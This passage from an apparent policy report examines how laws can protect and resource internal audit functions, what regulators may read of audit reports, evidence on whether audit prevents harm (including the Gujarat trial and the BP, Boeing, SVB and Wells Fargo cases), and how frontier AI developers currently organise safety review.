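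Change control can also miss a decline in auditing when a company grows quickly. If the company doubles the number of systems it runs but keeps the same 12 auditors, a full round of audits will take two years instead of one. The company has not reduced any commitment, so it may have nothing to report under a rule like the NRC's. A frontier AI developer could weaken its audit function in this way without cutting any posts. To prevent this, the law also needs a standing duty to provide enough resources, like the one in Condition 36, or a commitment that grows with the company, such as a promise to audit every high-risk system once a year.

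Another approach is to let someone other than management set the function's budget. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires US listed companies to provide the funding that the board's audit committee considers appropriate for paying the external auditor and the committee's own advisers. The provision does not cover internal audit, but legislators could extend it. Managers could then no longer reject a funding request simply by citing other priorities. The committee would still need to know what to ask for, and would probably learn that from the chief audit executive.

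### Which devices stop which threats

The table ranks these devices by how much protection they offer overall. The ranking is a judgement based on their terms, because nobody appears to have compared how well they work in practice.

| Device | Abolition | Starvation | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Licence Condition 36 | Strong, if the team is in the baseline | Fairly strong: covers money and staff, and the ONR can halt a cut | Weak |
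| US nuclear change control | Strong | Partial: protects only written commitments | Weak, but protects independence from cost and schedule |
| Facebook-style order | Strong for the named posts while the order lasts | Weak | Partial: management cannot threaten dismissal |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | Partial: the head of audit needs approval | Weak | Partial: a named director must protect independence |
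| Board approval for removing the head of audit | Weak: the board can still close the team | None | Partial, unless management dominates the board |
| General duty to provide adequate resources | Weak | Partial: the regulator must prove a shortage | None |

Condition 36 comes first because it combines a standing duty with control over changes. The US rule is more precise and makes it clearer to companies what they may do, but an operator can avoid much of it by promising little at the outset. A regulator that copied the US rule would need to insist on specific commitments before accepting a company's description of its audit function.

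The Facebook order protects the function better than the Senior Managers Regime because it removes management's power over dismissals, although the regime covers every bank, whether or not it has committed a violation. A board vote is the easiest protection to adopt and works well against an executive who wants to punish an auditor, but it does nothing when the directors themselves want fewer audits.

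A duty to notify the regulator of a change, like the one that covers OpenAI's safety committee, is weaker than a duty to obtain its approval. Notice gives the regulator time to object, but the regulator cannot stop the change unless it has other powers.

These devices are weakest against capture. They can remove some of an auditor's reasons to please management, such as fear of dismissal, but they cannot make the auditor ask difficult questions. To detect capture, a regulator has to read the auditors' reports and compare them with its own findings.

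## What the regulator may read of an internal audit

If a regulator reads audit reports to check for capture, the auditors and the staff they interview will know it. In the earlier sample finding, the auditors learned that teams under deadline pressure chose the "test pending" option, probably because an engineer told them. An engineer who expected a government inspector to read the explanation might have called it an oversight. The auditor might then have written that some approvals came before the final paperwork, which is accurate, but the board would have learned almost nothing from it.

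If the regulator cannot read internal audit reports, it will struggle to tell an effective audit function from an ineffective one, since both can say they completed the year's audit plan. US regulators of banks, medical devices and aviation have each handled this problem differently.

### Bank examiners read the working papers

Under the OCC's *Comptroller's Handbook*, examiners review a bank's audit reports, the managers' responses and the minutes of the audit committee. In every supervisory cycle they must also read a sample of the auditors' working papers, preferably from risky, new or fast-growing activities. They then rate the bank's audit programme as strong, satisfactory, insufficient or weak.

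Working papers can reveal capture that is not visible in the report. If an auditor's notes list 20 violations and the report mentions "minor exceptions", the examiner can see that somebody softened the finding. But examiners only check whether the papers support the conclusions and do not repeat the audit, so they can easily miss a problem the auditor noticed but never wrote down.

Examiners consider a more in-depth examination if insiders have tried to influence an audit. If managers try to restrict access to the bank's records, examiners should have the records verified, though the OCC expects this to be rare. A bank can also benefit from a good audit team, because examiners decide how far to rely on the team's work and can do less testing of their own where they trust it.

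Confidentiality rules make this access easier for banks to accept. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) says that confidential supervisory information generally consists of examination records and correspondence protected by the bank examination privilege. The regulator holds this privilege and can use it to resist a litigant's demand for its opinions about a bank, but a court may override it for good cause.

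Banks must keep the material confidential too. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) generally requires banks to get its approval before disclosing it, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026). In the summer of 2026, the FDIC and the OCC proposed letting banks share it with affiliates, service providers and merger partners without asking each time.

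These rules protect the examiner's assessment of the bank more than the audit report. Under the OCC's proposal, documents that a bank creates for its own business purposes are not confidential supervisory information, according to Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References*. An ordinary internal audit report seems to fit that description, so someone suing the bank could still demand a copy from the bank.

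A regulator that collects sensitive reports also becomes a target for hackers. In July 2026 the three federal bank regulators described how examiners can read highly sensitive material at the bank instead of copying it to government systems. They also promised to tell affected banks about a material data breach within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevents it (FDIC, 2026). An AI regulator could also use on-site reading for audits of how a developer protects its model files.

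### The FDA stops looking away

The FDA took the opposite approach in December 1978, in the laboratory rules that followed the Industrial Bio-Test scandal. It announced that it would not read or copy companies' internal quality audit reports, because it wanted the audits to be "candid and meaningful", as the FDA (2007) later put it in a guide for its inspectors. The policy even covered the status reports that a laboratory's quality assurance unit must write for management.

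During a routine inspection, the FDA could ask only for written certification that the audits had taken place and that the company had made any necessary corrections. It could still read the audit reports in litigation, under a warrant, or when it had a specific reason to inspect the sponsor or monitor of a clinical trial. It also kept access to the records that regulations require on product failures and manufacturing errors, so inspectors could see much of the evidence about defective products without reading the auditors' opinions.

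A regulation also protected the audit reports of medical device makers. The version reprinted by the FDA (2011) exempted them from inspection, but an executive had to certify on request that the audits had taken place, give their dates and confirm that the company had taken any required corrective action.

The exemption for device makers ended on 2 February 2026, when a new quality rule took effect. The rule adopts ISO 13485, an international standard that does not exempt audit reports. Companies had asked the FDA to keep the exemption. Comments from members of the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2022) proposed restoring the old text word for word. A partner at the law firm Morgan Lewis (2022) predicted a "chilling effect" from the change.

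The FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) gives the agency's reasons for refusing. Other regulators and outside auditors can already read these reports, companies have them readily available, and FDA investigators could already see complaints and the corrective actions that followed audits. Most of these reasons address a complaint about paperwork. Several companies had worried instead that audit reports would become less complete, and the FDA replied only that robust audits are fundamental to the "culture of quality" it expects.

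The FDA could have taken its point about other readers further. If being read by outsiders ruined internal audits, the audits of companies that sell devices abroad should already be poor, since outsiders already read them. But many of those outsiders work for certification bodies that the company pays, and an internal auditor may find them less intimidating than a federal investigator.

Investigators do not review internal audit files at every inspection. At a public question-and-answer session in April 2026, FDA staff said they expect to review internal auditing when they first inspect a site and before they approve certain high-risk devices. In other inspections, whether they review it depends on what they are looking for. If a design fault has led to a major recall, for example, they may want to know how the company audited its design process. Ropes & Gray's *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026)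 adds that investigators on most inspections need to examine only one topic in each of six areas, so they can finish without reading an audit report.

According to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), investigators may also read records from before February 2026, including reports that auditors wrote while the exemption was in force. Auditors in other industries could reasonably conclude that an agency can withdraw a promise of confidentiality by issuing a new rule. A promise in a statute would be harder to withdraw. The 2007 guide is still on the FDA's website, with a note directing device makers to the new rule, so drug-testing laboratories appear to keep the old protection for now.

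It is too early to know whether device companies write weaker reports. *Understanding FDA's Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR* (Mullen and Baumhardt, 2026) leaves the question open. *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA had done just over 100 inspections under the new rule by early May. At the same conference, a lawyer from Johnson & Johnson said the company was training its staff and being "more careful" with the language of internal audits, so that they present the context accurately. This could make the reports more precise or more guarded. Another lawyer on the panel said nobody had yet raised the problem with him.

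### Aviation protects people who report

Aviation regulators want to hear about mistakes that no inspection would reveal, such as a pilot misreading an altitude without harming anyone. Since 1976 NASA, the US space agency, has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, and it removes names before sharing the reports. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does, may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can also usually avoid a penalty if the FAA discovers it another way.

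Airlines can get similar treatment. The FAA generally forgoes a fine if an airline promptly reports its own violation, stops it and fixes the cause. A 1996 law lets the agency withhold voluntarily supplied safety information from the public if disclosure would discourage people from supplying more.

Such protection can shelter a company that has not fixed the problem it reported. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required checks for fuselage cracks on dozens of aircraft. It kept flying some of them for days afterwards, and an FAA supervisor who was close to the airline accepted its report. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and in 2009 the airline agreed to pay $7.5 million.

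Aviation rules mainly protect information that people volunteer, whereas a compulsory audit produces reports even if the company doesn't want them. An AI regulator could combine the two by reading every audit report under a rule that neither it nor the company may punish engineers for honest mistakes they described to the auditors. This would address the fear of punishment that keeps staff quiet, but it would do less for auditors who worry about embarrassing their employer.

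### Audits run through lawyers

A company may also try to keep an audit secret by claiming a privilege, a legal right to withhold evidence. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied it to what employees told a company's lawyers during an internal investigation. The privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, so an engineer who told a lawyer that a test was late would still have to answer questions about the test under oath, and the logs would remain available.

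An AI developer could therefore have its lawyers commission the safety audits, but courts would ask why it wanted them. In 2014 a federal appeals court let the defence contractor KBR withhold records of an internal investigation because obtaining legal advice was one of the investigation's significant purposes. The court did so even though federal rules required KBR to have a compliance programme, so a legal duty to audit does not automatically defeat attorney-client privilege.

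Capital One, a US bank, had less success withholding a report on a 2019 breach in which hackers stole its customers' data. Its lawyers had commissioned the report from a security firm, and the bank claimed protection under the work product doctrine, which covers documents that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. A court ordered the bank to hand the report over in 2020, because the bank would have wanted a similar report anyway and had shared this one with about 50 employees and four regulators. A yearly safety audit looks more like this report than like KBR's investigation, since the audit's main purpose is to inform the board.

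Running audits through lawyers can also make them less useful. To preserve the privilege, lawyers limit who sees a report and may prefer to give their conclusions orally, so the engineers who have to repair a faulty access system might never read the finding about it.

Some companies invoke a self-critical analysis privilege, which would let them keep honest reviews of their own failings confidential. It comes from a 1970 case in which a federal court withheld the minutes of a hospital's staff meetings from the family of a patient who had died, because doctors might not speak frankly if a court could later read their comments. Courts have disagreed about the privilege since, and the Supreme Court has never recognised it. In 1992 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a cruise line's routine safety reviews, partly because companies have good reason to prevent accidents anyway. Courts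 have been especially reluctant to accept it against government agencies, so an AI developer could not count on it to keep an internal audit from a regulator.

Waiver is a more practical problem. In most US courts, a company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to a regulator loses the privilege against everyone else, including people suing it. Congress made an exception in 2006 for documents banks give their supervisors. Without a similar exception, an AI developer's lawyers would have a legitimate reason to fight every request from the regulator.

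### Evidence on candour

Most of the argument about candour rests on predictions by people with an interest in the answer. The closest experimental evidence comes from Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), who gave 172 experienced internal auditors a case about the risk of fraud. They varied how high the risk was and whether the auditors would report to management or to the board's audit committee. When the risk was high, auditors reporting to the committee felt more personally threatened than those reporting to management, and they rated the risk lower.

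This result casts some doubt on the standard advice that auditors should report to the board, because it suggests that a more powerful reader can make auditors more cautious. But the case was hypothetical and the reader was not a regulator. A government inspector might intimidate auditors more than directors do, or might intimidate them less because the inspector does not control their careers.

A 2001 Danish law gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment, and the number of reports they filed rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so these protections cannot explain the whole increase.

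The evidence from environmental audits is less encouraging. In the 1990s many US states passed laws that kept companies' environmental audits confidential or reduced penalties for violations that companies disclosed. The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed plants in 1998 and found no significant difference in auditing between states with and without such laws. The survey measured only whether companies carried out audits, so the laws may still have made audit reports franker.

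The FDA's new rule makes a better test possible. Researchers could compare device makers' audit reports from before and after February 2026 to see whether the number of serious findings fell while complaints and recalls stayed the same. Companies would have to share the reports, which they may be even less willing to do now.

### Options between full access and none

A regulator needs audit reports less when it has other evidence. In the years when the FDA did not read audits, it still saw complaints and recalls. An AI regulator may have few such signals before a serious accident, which is a good reason to start with access like that of bank examiners. Legislators who consider this too intrusive could choose narrower access.

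The least burdensome option is certification, as in the old device rule. A certificate reveals nothing sensitive, and an executive who knowingly lies to a federal agency commits a crime. But a company whose audits are superficial can still certify truthfully, as with the NYSE's certificate. The certificate would be more informative if the chief audit executive signed it too and it stated how many planned audits the company had dropped, how long auditors had waited for records, and how many findings were overdue.

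A regulator could instead require reports of only severe or overdue findings. For example, an AI developer might have to report any high-graded finding still open 90 days after its original due date. Managers could keep a finding private by fixing it on time, which is what the regulator wants, but they would also have even more reason to argue for a "medium" grade.

US listed companies must publicly disclose material weaknesses, the most serious flaws in their financial controls, but not lesser ones. Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of such weaknesses, and found that only about a third had disclosed them at the time. Some of the others may not have known about the weaknesses, but all of them had a reason to classify them as minor. A regulator that received only findings above a severity threshold would therefore also need to read a sample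 of those just below it.

Under inspection on request, the company keeps its audit reports until the regulator asks for one, much as in most FDA device inspections now. This saves the regulator time, but auditors must still write every report knowing that an inspector might read it. The regulator also has to know what to ask for, so the company should give it an up-to-date list of all audits, with their subjects, dates and grades. After an incident involving a biological test, an inspector could request the latest audit of those tests, or see from the list that there was none.

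## What the record shows about whether internal audit prevents harm

An inspector who finds that nobody audited the biological tests can't know whether an audit would have prevented the incident. The case for requiring internal audit therefore depends on whether it usually reduces harm, and the evidence on this is indirect. Most of the quantitative research concerns financial reporting and is correlational. Researchers compare companies with strong audit teams to those with weaker ones, which may also differ in many other ways. For physical safety, the evidence comes mainly from accident investigations.

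### Fraud and company accounts

Ege (2013), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, combined survey data from the Institute of Internal Auditors with public records of misconduct by executives. The sample had 1,398 annual observations of 617 companies from 2000 to 2009. Ege scored the audit teams on their size, experience, certification, training and relationship with the board's audit committee, and on whether the company used them to train future managers. Misconduct meant a credible allegation that executives had intentionally broken the law, for example through accounting fraud or bribery. Ege took these allegations from US enforcement actions and settled shareholder lawsuits.

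Such allegations arose in 9.9% of the company-years. The probability was about 2.3 percentage points lower when an audit team scored one standard deviation above the average, or roughly 76 cases per 1,000 company-years instead of 99.

Ege (2015) controlled for the quality of boards, audit committees and external auditors, and the result held after also controlling for the quality of internal controls. But an honest chief executive may both hire good auditors and commit less fraud, and no survey fully measures honesty. The data also include only misconduct that came to light, so the study understates how much fraud good auditors prevent if they help to expose it, and overstates it if they help companies deal with fraud quietly.

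Ege found that companies with misconduct had weaker audit teams during the misconduct than similar companies, and later hired more experienced and better-certified auditors. The later hiring suggests that they believe better auditors help, but a company in disgrace also has a reason to hire people whose qualifications look good to investors.

When Ege measured competence and objectivity separately, only competence was associated with less misconduct. This casts doubt on the emphasis in many laws, which require auditors to be independent but mention their skills only briefly. Independence may still matter, because a survey can record whom auditors report to but not whether they are willing to displease a senior manager.

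Another possible explanation is that independence helps only competent auditors. In *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016) tested whether the effects of competence and independence depend on each other, and found that internal audit was effective at monitoring financial reporting only when the team had both. A study that averages the effect of independence across skilled and unskilled teams could therefore miss its benefit to skilled ones.

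Prawitt, Smith and Wood (2009), in *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management*, studied a milder kind of misbehaviour called earnings management, in which managers use accounting choices to make profits look better or steadier than they are. They measured it by looking for unusual accounting adjustments and for companies that only just met or beat analysts' profit forecasts. Companies with better internal audit managed their earnings less by both measures. But an unusual year can look like manipulation on these measures, so they are weaker evidence of wrongdoing than an enforcement action.

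Not every study links better internal audit to better accounts. The initial results of *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality*, which used survey data from Malaysia, linked it to more unusual adjustments. One possible reason is that companies with messy accounts invest in better auditors. The same problem could affect studies of AI developers, since a company might expand its audit team after a serious incident.

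The results from financial auditing may also overstate what auditors could do for AI safety. Accountants have detailed rules for deciding whether a figure is wrong, and errors often surface later when a company corrects its accounts. Auditors of tests for dangerous AI capabilities have no agreed method, and in most cases no later event shows whether the test was right.

### Injuries and deaths

Research on workplace safety is less encouraging. *Weighing the pig never made it heavier*, a 2011 paper on audits of workplace safety systems, argued that these audits had become a ritual. The failures it listed included leaving workers out, producing paperwork only for the audit, pursuing a good score instead of a safer workplace, and using auditors who lacked independence or skill. These failures are plausible, but listing them does not show how common they are.

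Wassenaar (2024), in *Twice as likely to die*, asked why safety auditing may not have had the intended effect in New Zealand, where people are twice as likely to be killed at work as in Australia and seven times as likely as in the UK. National death rates are a poor test of auditing, though, because countries differ in how many people work in dangerous jobs such as forestry, and British and Australian companies carry out safety audits too.

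The evidence for government inspections is better. California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs. Outside checks can therefore prevent physical harm, at least when the inspectors can issue fines. Internal auditors cannot issue fines, so the result supports internal audit only if someone with authority acts on their findings.

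### The Gujarat trial

The most rigorous experiment on how auditors' terms of work affect their honesty took place in Gujarat, India. The state requires many polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year randomised trial that the researchers ran with the regulator to test a different arrangement.

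The existing rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for inaccurate reports. But each plant still chose and paid its own auditor. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than the researchers' estimate of what a proper audit cost at most plants. Some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

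To check the audit reports, Duflo and colleagues had technical agencies repeat the readings at the same places. Under the existing system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just below it, perhaps because a very low reading from a dirty plant would have looked suspicious.

The trial covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers changed four things:

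- they assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit;
- a technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits;
- in the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Auditors at these plants were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The plants then reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut the most, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

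The trial can't show that central payment alone solved the problem, because all four changes were introduced together. Without spot checks, an auditor with a guaranteed fee might have taken the money without visiting the site. The researchers also found some evidence, though not from the randomisation, that linking pay to accuracy further improved reporting.

The Gujarat trial bears on internal audit only by analogy. Internal auditors are employees of the company they check, and if a regulator assigned and paid them instead, they would be external auditors. The Gujarat auditors also reported to a regulator that could close a plant, while internal auditors report to a board. Still, a company can prevent managers who want a clean report from controlling an auditor's pay, and a regulator can repeat some of the auditor's work. At an AI developer, the regulator might rerun a random sample of safety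 tests on the saved versions of the models and compare the results with the audit files.

### BP Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Liquid and vapour escaped through a vent and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. According to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), everyone who died was in or near trailers, some of which stood 121 feet from the vent.

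BP's internal safety reviewers had known for years that the refinery was in poor condition. The Board published more than 20 documents from its investigation, including internal BP safety audits, and many of the documents describe the effects of cost cuts. In 2004 BP's internal auditors reviewed 35 business units, including Texas City, and found widespread tolerance of breaches of basic safety rules. The refinery's safety department warned in its plan for 2005 that someone might die at the site within 12 to 18 months.

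These warnings reached senior managers, who responded with several safety programmes. Many of these concentrated on personal injuries and on following procedures, and did little to prevent explosions. Meanwhile, executives asked the refineries to cut their budgets by another 25% for 2005.

At the CSB's urging, BP set up and paid for an independent panel, chaired by the former US secretary of state James Baker. The panel found "material deficiencies" in safety at all five of BP's US refineries, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*. It also criticised BP's audits for concentrating on whether the legally required systems existed and paying too little attention to whether they kept the plants safe. An audit that tests only the design of a safety system has the same weakness, because it doesn't check whether the system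 works in practice.

The panel recommended a better audit system and an independent monitor who would report to BP's board for five years. CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reported that the panel found no evidence that BP had intentionally withheld money from safety, while the Chemical Safety Board blamed drastic cost-cutting. If the Chemical Safety Board was right, a better audit report might have changed little, because the repairs needed money that auditors do not control. BP appointed a monitor, but in October 2009 the US workplace safety regulator proposed $87 million in new fines, largely because BP had not fixed hazards at Texas City as it had promised in 2005.

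### Boeing's certification staff

Boeing employs engineers who approve parts of its aircraft designs on behalf of the FAA. Like internal auditors, they check the work of the company that pays them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents felt they might be under undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor reading led a flight-control system to push the nose down repeatedly. Investigators for a US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing certification engineer had asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could mislead the system. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had also taken more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated by mistake, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Some certification staff knew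 of this result, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared it with the FAA.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which makes it unlawful for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with these engineers. A supervisor who does so can personally face a civil penalty. Interference includes threats, harassment, and assigning the engineers duties that conflict with their certification work. The rule on conflicting duties is useful because a manager who would never threaten an engineer may still fill the engineer's week with other tasks.

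An expert panel created by the same Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation. Some remained, because managers could still affect the engineers' pay and layoff rankings.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. It had bought long-term bonds that lost much of their value when interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage their risks. It also blamed its own supervisors for underestimating the bank's weaknesses and doing too little about those they found.

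Weak internal audit was one of the problems the supervisors had found. The Federal Reserve's record shows that on 2 November 2021, 16 months before the bank failed, they formally criticised its "weak risk management and audit oversight of liquidity". Liquidity is a bank's ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it. In May 2022 they also criticised the effectiveness of the audit function as a whole.

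The supervisors then began drafting an informal agreement that covered the audit programme and several other problems. The Federal Reserve's review, quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, found that the drafting took more than seven months and that the bank failed before the supervisors delivered the agreement. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* attributed part of the problem to a policy change that had made supervision less assertive.

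A stronger audit team might have challenged a change the bank's managers made in April 2022. After a model showed that the bank was taking more interest-rate risk than its limits allowed, they changed the assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits. The reported risk fell, although the bank still owned the same bonds. An AI developer could do something similar by loosening the pass mark after an AI model failed a safety test. Auditors can catch this if they check when a threshold changed and what evidence supported the change.

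### Wells Fargo

Under pressure to meet sales targets, thousands of Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' consent, even though the bank had most of the formal audit structure a regulator would ask for. Its audit department had about 1,100 people, and its chief auditor, David Julian, reported to the chair of the board's audit committee. The bank was also subject to the OCC's heightened standards.

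According to the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), the auditors also knew about the misconduct. In January 2013 Paul McLinko, who ran the retail bank's audits, learned that the head of internal investigations considered sales integrity his main concern and blamed much of the problem on sales targets. That November, McLinko received a notice about 177 bankers suspected of faking deposits into accounts, 30 of whom had already lost their jobs. He admitted that he had neither read all of it nor passed it on to Julian. Julian had read about the misconduct in the Los Angeles Times in October and raised it with a committee of managers.

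The auditors did not then test the controls that should have stopped it. In 2014 they audited telephone and online sales, but not sales in the branches, where employees were opening the accounts. They planned one audit of branch account opening for 2015, but in October McLinko approved removing sales practices from its scope. Reports to the board's audit committee in November and the following February still described sales practices as a focus of the audit. Julian testified that he did not learn of the change until March 2016.

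Meanwhile, the board heard mostly good news. In May 2015 Julian told its risk committee that audits had found no systemic problems. This may have been literally true, but only because nobody had audited the part of the bank where the problem was. When the scandal broke in September 2016, he wrote to a colleague that he would like to say they had tested for such activity in the retail bank, but "I don't think we did."

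Julian argued that his team had monitored the business while managers were changing the controls, and that he didn't need to tell directors what they already knew. The OCC rejected both arguments. McLinko himself had testified that monitoring could not establish whether controls worked, and auditors who waited for controls to stop changing might wait years. Waiting is especially a problem at AI developers, whose controls change with almost every model.

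In January 2025 the OCC imposed penalties of $7 million on Julian and $1.5 million on McLinko. Both appealed, and in April the OCC settled with them for $100,000 and $50,000, along with orders about their future conduct. The settlement ended the appeal, so no federal court decided whether the OCC's account was right.

Some evidence supports the auditors. American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off* quotes a May 2015 email in which an OCC examiner wrote that the problem was management, and that blaming audit gave managers a "free ride". Julian accused the OCC of pursuing him to distract from its own failures, and the OCC had acknowledged in 2017 that it was slow to act on the bank's sales practices. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reports that the agency also dropped a $10 million penalty against the retail bank's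 former risk officer. Still, Julian agreed in testimony that a competent auditor with his knowledge would have audited controls that could prevent the misconduct, so the gap in the audit plan is hard to dispute.

### Missed hazards and ignored findings

When an inquiry concludes that the audits failed, it may mean that the auditors missed the hazard or that managers ignored what they found. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, looked for such conclusions in 44 reports on major accidents. They collected statements about what an audit could have done but did not do, and sorted them into nine types of failure in four groups:

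- auditors misjudged how serious a threat was;
- audits did not lead to timely action as known problems got worse;
- audits did not help people manage issues effectively, which led to confusion about the purpose and scope of audits;
- audits concentrated on paperwork instead of critical hazards, or missed a threat while praising the site's performance.

Hutchinson and colleagues call the last of these "failing silently". It may be worse than having no audit, because directors who have just read a favorable report are less likely to ask questions. In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander use "probative blindness" to mean safety work that reassures people without good reason. Julian's statement to the risk committee seems to be an example.

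The four company cases went wrong at different points, and stronger auditor independence would not have fixed all of them.

| Case | Where the check broke down | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| BP Texas City | Auditors found serious weaknesses, but managers did not do enough about them | Deadlines for repairs, enforced by the board or a regulator |
| Boeing | Staff knew of a danger that never reached the regulator | Direct contact with the regulator, and protection of their pay and jobs |
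| Silicon Valley Bank | Audit oversight of liquidity was weak, and supervisors acted slowly | More capable auditors and a firm deadline from the supervisor |
| Wells Fargo | Auditors knew of the misconduct but did not test the relevant controls | A comparison of the audit plan with the bank's own list of its highest risks |

Wells Fargo's auditors knew about the hazard but never audited it properly, so managers had no finding to act on or ignore. Of these failures, this one would have been the easiest for an outsider to spot in advance. The bank's risk committee rated sales conduct among its highest risks from 2014, and a supervisor who compared those ratings with the audit plan could have seen that nobody was testing the branches.

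### Accidents that did not happen

Famous failures are a biased sample, because an accident that an audit prevents leaves no inquiry report. Suppose that 1,000 plants with internal auditors each have a hazard that will cause an explosion unless someone fixes it. There will be 100 explosions if the auditors get 900 of the hazards fixed, and 1,000 if they get none fixed. In both cases, investigators will find a failed audit behind every explosion, so the inquiry reports will look much the same even though the auditors prevented 90% of the disasters in the first case.

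Accident reports therefore can't show how often internal audit works. They are also prone to hindsight bias, since a warning that looks obvious afterwards may have been one of hundreds at the time. But a single report can disprove the claim that a particular safeguard is enough. The Wells Fargo case shows that a large audit department that reports directly to the board can leave a known danger untested for years.

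The statistical studies include companies where nothing went wrong, so they can estimate how often good audit teams and good outcomes go together, but they show little about what the auditors did. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it likely that skilled and independent auditors prevent some harm, provided that they test the most serious risks and someone makes managers act on the results. The evidence doesn't support a numerical estimate for AI, because the roughly one-quarter reduction in Ege's study concerns alleged crimes by executives, and nobody knows whether it would apply to accidents with AI models.

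A regulator also could not use accident counts at AI developers to find out whether internal audit prevents harm. A simple comparison would need about 2,400 company-years with strong audit teams, and as many with ordinary ones, to reliably detect a fall from 9.9% to 7.6% a year, the difference in Ege's study. With three companies in each group, collecting that much data would take 800 years.

A regulator could learn more quickly by testing the auditors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. At an AI developer, the regulator and the board could have someone plant harmless faults, such as a test record with the wrong model version, in the files that auditors will examine. If the auditors found only 20 of 50 planted faults, the regulator would know within a year that they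 were missing most errors of that kind. The test would reveal less about hazards that nobody had thought to plant.

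## Safety organisations at frontier AI developers today

Outsiders often can't tell whether a frontier AI developer has anyone auditing its safety work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) have each published a safety framework, but these frameworks contain much more about who assesses a model before release than about who checks the assessment.

### Who decides and who checks

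Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Staff experts draft it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The report needs the approval of the board and the Trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose much of the risk.

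The Responsible Scaling Officer's job spans the three lines. The officer approves release decisions, which is first-line work, and also oversees compliance with the company's policy and receives reports of noncompliance. Staff can send these reports to another executive instead, and at least one director must receive any report about the officer. Even so, an internal auditor could not hold this job, because they would be checking decisions they had approved.

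Two of Anthropic's commitments come closer to third-line work. The company promises a regular internal review of how it carries out the policy, but the policy does not specify who does the review or who sees the result. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. That review does not assess the quality of the outcomes, so a badly reasoned report could pass if the right people approved it.

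Anthropic also has a team called Internal Audit. The company's job advertisement *Head of Business Controls* describes a financial audit programme ahead of its share offering, and *Head of IT SOX* covers the computer controls behind its accounts. In a third advertisement, for a security post, Anthropic sought someone to work with Internal Audit and others to define controls for autonomous AI operators. The auditors therefore have some contact with AI risk, but helping to define a control is advisory work, and it is unclear whether they also test safety controls.

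In 2024 Anthropic described its board as the third line, but part-time directors could hardly pull logs and compare dates themselves.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The committee's powers also rest on agreements with two state attorneys general.

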